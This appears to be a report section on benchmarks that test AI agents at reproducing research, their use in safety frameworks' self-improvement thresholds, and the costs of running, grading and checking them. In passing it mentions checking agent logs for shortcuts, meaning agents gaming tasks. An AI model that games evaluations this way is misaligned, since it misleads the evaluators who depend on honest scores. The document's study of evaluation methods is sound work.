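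Keeping a discovery secret would make the test last longer, but researchers usually want to publish. RECLAIM's designers expect the benchmark to expire, so they made it possible to rebuild it each year from new conference papers.

### What safety frameworks need to know

Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench for use in safety frameworks, which set thresholds at which a company should take stronger precautions. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it helps the company's researchers about as much as a skilled research engineer would. "Critical" involves fully automated AI research.

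The case for reproduction tests is that they measure skills an AI researcher would need, and evaluators can check the work against the published result. The skills PaperBench tests are closer to the "High" threshold than to "Critical", because much of a research engineer's job is to implement ideas that other people have chosen.

The argument against relying on reproduction tests is that the agent doesn't have to choose a question or decide what evidence would answer it. In the shadow evaluations, agents could do the engineering but made these decisions badly. A high reproduction score is therefore weak evidence that a model is close to "Critical". A low score is also imperfect evidence that a model is far from it, since the NatureBench agents sometimes matched published results without being able to reproduce the original methods.

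METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol partly by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. METR did not consider this measurement robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model had not reached the "Critical" threshold. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

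Records of how a laboratory uses its own models could be more direct evidence than any benchmark. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this.

How much weight reproduction tests deserve depends partly on how AI research makes progress. If the important advances require good judgement about open questions, agents that can only reproduce and optimise will speed up AI research less. But agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks with a clear measure of success, such as training a small language model more efficiently. If a large share of progress comes from such work, agents could speed up research considerably before they can write a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how large that share is.

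## What these evaluations cost

Testing an agent involves building the tasks, running the agent, grading its work, and checking the logs for shortcuts and faulty tasks. The cost of running the agent depends mostly on model prices, as does grading when a language model does it. Building tasks and checking logs mainly require skilled people's time, so those costs do not fall when model prices do.

### PaperBench's bill in 2025

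Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt at one paper by o1, in the IterativeAgent scaffold, cost $400 in model use. Grading it with o3-mini cost another $66. For all 20 papers, the costs add up as follows:

| | Full test | Code-Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | 20 × $400 = $8,000 | About $4,000 |
| Grading | 20 × $66 = $1,320 | 20 × $10 = $200 |
| One run | $9,320 | About $4,200 |
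| Three runs | $27,960 | About $12,600 |

The Code-Dev figure assumes attempts take half as long. The full test also needs a graphics processor for 12 hours per paper. At $1.50 an hour, the rate used in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), that adds $360 per run.

### Expert labour

These figures leave out the cost of writing the rubrics. Each rubric took several weeks and many tens of hours of work. Assuming an average of 50 hours per rubric at $100 an hour, the 20 rubrics would have cost $100,000, about as much as ten runs of the full test. Later users don't have to pay this again, but anyone who adds papers has to pay for new rubrics. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write good enough rubrics. Models better than o1 could eventually do more of this work.

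Grading by hand would also be expensive. When comparing judges, Starace and colleagues assumed that an expert paid $100 an hour needs 12 hours to grade each attempt. Grading one run of 20 papers would then cost $24,000, about 18 times as much as with o3-mini. Twelve hours may be too low, since grading took tens of hours per paper in their early trials.

The comparison with people also cost money. Their best attempts at the four papers took 168 hours in total, which would cost $16,800 at the same rate of $100 an hour, although experiments ran unattended for some of that time. The eight attempts that ended after the first week would add to that total.

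Checking tasks can take more work as agents improve, because stronger agents reach faults that weaker ones missed. To repair and extend CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues examined 63 candidate tasks in addition to the original 45, and kept only 29 of the 63. Language models helped search the logs, but people still had to read many of them.

Shared software can reduce some of this labour. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week before HAL, and that HAL's common interface cut this to hours.

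### HAL's budget

HAL's 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. Each attempt at a PaperBench paper, including grading, cost about 250 times as much. Running one agent on PaperBench three times would produce only 60 rollouts and cost 70% as much as all of HAL's.

The cost of a HAL evaluation varies widely by benchmark. An evaluation cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench and over $450 on Online Mind2Web. The HAL team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected to pay about $20,000, half as much as it spent on everything else.

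On CORE-Bench Hard, Princeton University lists costs from about $2 to $510 for 45 papers. These runs are all from 2025, and the accuracy figures use automatic grading:

| Model and scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 78% | $87 | $1.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 62% | $68 | $1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent | 51% | $412 | $9.16 |
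| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent | 42% | $169 | $3.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, CORE-Agent | 20% | $13 | $0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HAL Generalist | 9% | $2 | $0.05 |

GPT-5's better run solved 27% of the tasks for $32. The most accurate agent on this benchmark cost about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent.

### Errors in the published costs

Some of HAL's cost figures are badly wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the cost of 333 runs from HAL's logs, using one price list for all of them. Their formula for each call to a model is:

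cost = (I − R − W) × input price + R × read price + W × write price + O × output price

I and O are the numbers of input and output tokens. R is the number of input tokens the provider reads from a cache of text it has already processed, and W is the number it writes to that cache. If ordinary input costs $15 per million tokens and cached input costs $1.50, an agent that sends a million input tokens, 900,000 of them from the cache, should be charged $2.85 for input. Ignoring the cache would give $15.

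For the typical run, the published and recalculated costs were the same, but the largest published figure was 11.7 times too high. HAL seems to have counted cached tokens twice in its logs for two runs of Anthropic models. The leaderboard lists one of these runs at $1,789.67, but it should cost about $180. This is probably the $1,790 run among the closely ranked SWE-bench Verified Mini agents, so the true spread of costs in that group is likely narrower.

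Other differences arose because HAL priced 16 o3 runs at the model's original rates, which were five times the later ones. The highest cost that Hugging Face cites for a HAL run is $2,829, for an o3 agent on GAIA. If that run was one of the 16, it would cost about $570 at the later rates.

### Cheaper grading and fewer runs

PaperBench Code-Dev costs less than half as much to run as the full PaperBench, but it can't show whether the code works, and its scores only roughly predict scores on the full version.

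The choice of judge can affect the cost even more. Grading 20 papers with o1 would cost $16,600, twice as much as running the agent, with almost the same accuracy as o3-mini. GPT-4o mini would cost only $160, but its verdicts were not much better than random. Starace and colleagues also released an experimental judge that cut grading costs to about a tenth in early tests.

Running PaperBench once instead of three times would save $18,640. For o1 in IterativeAgent, the average over three runs had a standard error of 0.7 points, so a single run would have a standard error of about 0.7 × √3, or 1.2 points. That is precise enough to distinguish o1's 24.4% from o3-mini's 8.5%, but may be too imprecise to distinguish two agents a few points apart. These errors don't include how much scores would change with a different set of papers.

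Evaluators who want to measure reliability can't skip repeats, and Hugging Face estimates that running everything in HAL eight times would cost about $320,000.

### Running only tasks of middling difficulty

Evaluators can also leave out tasks that reveal little about which agent is better. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested the simple rule of keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved.

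The rule comes from the statistics of exams. If p is an agent's chance of solving a task, the information the result gives about the agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only 0.05 at 95%, so a task that almost every agent solves does little to distinguish between them.

Ndzomga applied the rule to Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven HAL benchmarks. To make the test fair, Ndzomga selected tasks without using results from the agents to be ranked. Some versions of the test selected tasks using only results from agents that had joined the leaderboard earlier, and others excluded results from every agent with a particular scaffold. The table shows how closely the resulting rankings correlate with those from the full benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same. The column for random tasks averages 100 random selections of the same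 size.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Rank correlation | With random tasks | Median saving per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | $70 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | $39 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | $10 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | $95 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | $189 |
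| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | $44 |

On the first few benchmarks, randomly selected tasks did nearly as well on average, but an evaluator makes only one selection, and an unlucky one can be much worse. On Online Mind2Web, the worst random selection had a correlation of 0.54.

Predicted rankings stayed more accurate than predicted scores when agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. When Ndzomga left out one agent at a time and used the best selection method for each benchmark, the chosen tasks predicted 90% of the variation in scores on the full benchmark. For agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, this fell to 65%, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. A new scaffold may make the chosen tasks easier relative to the rest, which distorts the predicted scores, but better agents still tend to solve more of them. Ndzomga therefore advises evaluators to report rankings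 from the shorter test rather than raw scores.

Even with unfamiliar scaffolds, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. This may be less helpful for choosing among the best agents, because leaderboards include many weak agents that are easy to tell from strong ones, and the wrongly ordered pairs are probably mostly agents with similar scores. With only 15 tasks from CORE-Bench, one task changes an agent's score by almost seven percentage points.

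The method also needs results from earlier runs of the full benchmark. Ndzomga recommends first testing five to ten agents on every task, and about 15 for stable results. The method failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. The savings are least dependable for the newest agents, because after a large jump in ability an agent may solve nearly all the chosen tasks, and evaluators then have to run the full benchmark again.

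A shorter test can also mislead buyers about cost. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Srinivasan and Menzies found that an attempt cost $2.59 on average for a medium-difficulty task and $4.38 for a hard one. Estimating the cost of the whole benchmark from medium-difficulty tasks gave a figure about 20% too low. Measuring costs on a separate random sample almost eliminated the error. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) adds that a partial test can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks.

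According to Hugging Face, evaluators can shrink some single-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking. For agent benchmarks, the factor is only about 2 to 3.5. These benchmarks have fewer tasks to drop, and each remaining task still requires a long rollout.

### Finding one good agent

A company that needs only one agent doesn't need a full ranking. Srinivasan and Menzies tested successive halving, which gives every candidate an equal share of a small budget, drops the worse half, and repeats with those that remain. They simulated it with HAL's records of 34 runs on 48 SWE-bench tasks. They calculated that the full set of runs had cost $5,400. In the simulation, successive halving needed $354, or 6.6% of that, to meet their target of choosing an acceptable agent 80% of the time.

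An agent counts as "acceptable" if it is within the buyer's price limit and its accuracy is not significantly different from that of the best agent within that limit. This standard is loose. With only 48 tasks, an agent 14.6 points behind the leader met it. When the method could spend more, it did better than the standard requires. With a quarter of the full budget, its choices were on average 1.4 points less accurate than the best affordable agent, though it found the best one only 60.5% of the time. The main simulation also assumed that evaluators know what each attempt will cost before they run it, which they usually don't.

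### Why falling prices may not make new tests cheaper

The price of a given level of performance is falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study of five maths, science and games benchmarks for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that it fell by about 47% per quarter, or a factor of about 13 per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level science test, on which a score of 75% cost $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

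The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold per year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold per year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower overall fall of five- to tenfold per year. The study had too little data on SWE-bench Verified, its only software-engineering test, to rule out the possibility of no improvement.

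If PaperBench followed Roodman's trend, matching o1's 24.4% would have cost about $700 after a year instead of $9,320. This is only an illustration, because Roodman did not study agents that work for hours. Evaluators also usually want to test the newest agent rather than match last year's score, and the newest agent may use a more expensive model or produce more text. If the price per token halves but the agent uses three times as many tokens, the test costs 50% more.

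Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified barely changed, though some models cost thousands of dollars to evaluate. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of the three recent models.

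A new agent can also be cheaper to run, as Claude Opus 4.5 was on CORE-Bench. But once agents solve nearly all of a benchmark, evaluators tend to move to longer and harder tasks. Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research allowed each agent to spend up to $3,000 on model use for a single question.

Computing time for experiments is a separate expense. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 competitions. That makes 1,800 hours, or $2,700 at Hugging Face's rate, regardless of the model's price.

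### Who can afford to check

A university group can afford most single runs in HAL. Ndzomga's median costs for one run on each of seven HAL benchmarks add up to about $790. Long tasks and repeated comparisons are much harder to pay for. Testing six agents three times each on PaperBench would cost about $168,000 at the 2025 figures, not including the cost of checking the logs.

Outside researchers therefore often test less than the companies do. RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and Salle and colleagues used only three of PaperBench's 20 papers. Such tests are useful, but they provide little independent evidence about how the leading models perform on the full benchmarks, so the public depends largely on what the companies report.

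Outside funding can help pay for evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues had support from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and OpenAI gave them credits to run its models. Evaluators who rely on such credits need the goodwill of the companies they test, though the credits are not evidence of bias and anyone can check HAL's logs. Gundlach and colleagues note that private firms such as Artificial Analysis can afford to test many models but publish only part of their data.

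Hugging Face recommends that evaluators share complete results in a common format, so that others don't have to pay for the same runs again. This wouldn't weaken the tests, but it is harder with held-out tasks because the logs can reveal the tasks.

Even a large budget doesn't guarantee access to a model. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their PaperBench results, but they could not finish the runs because Anthropic limits how many requests a customer can make.
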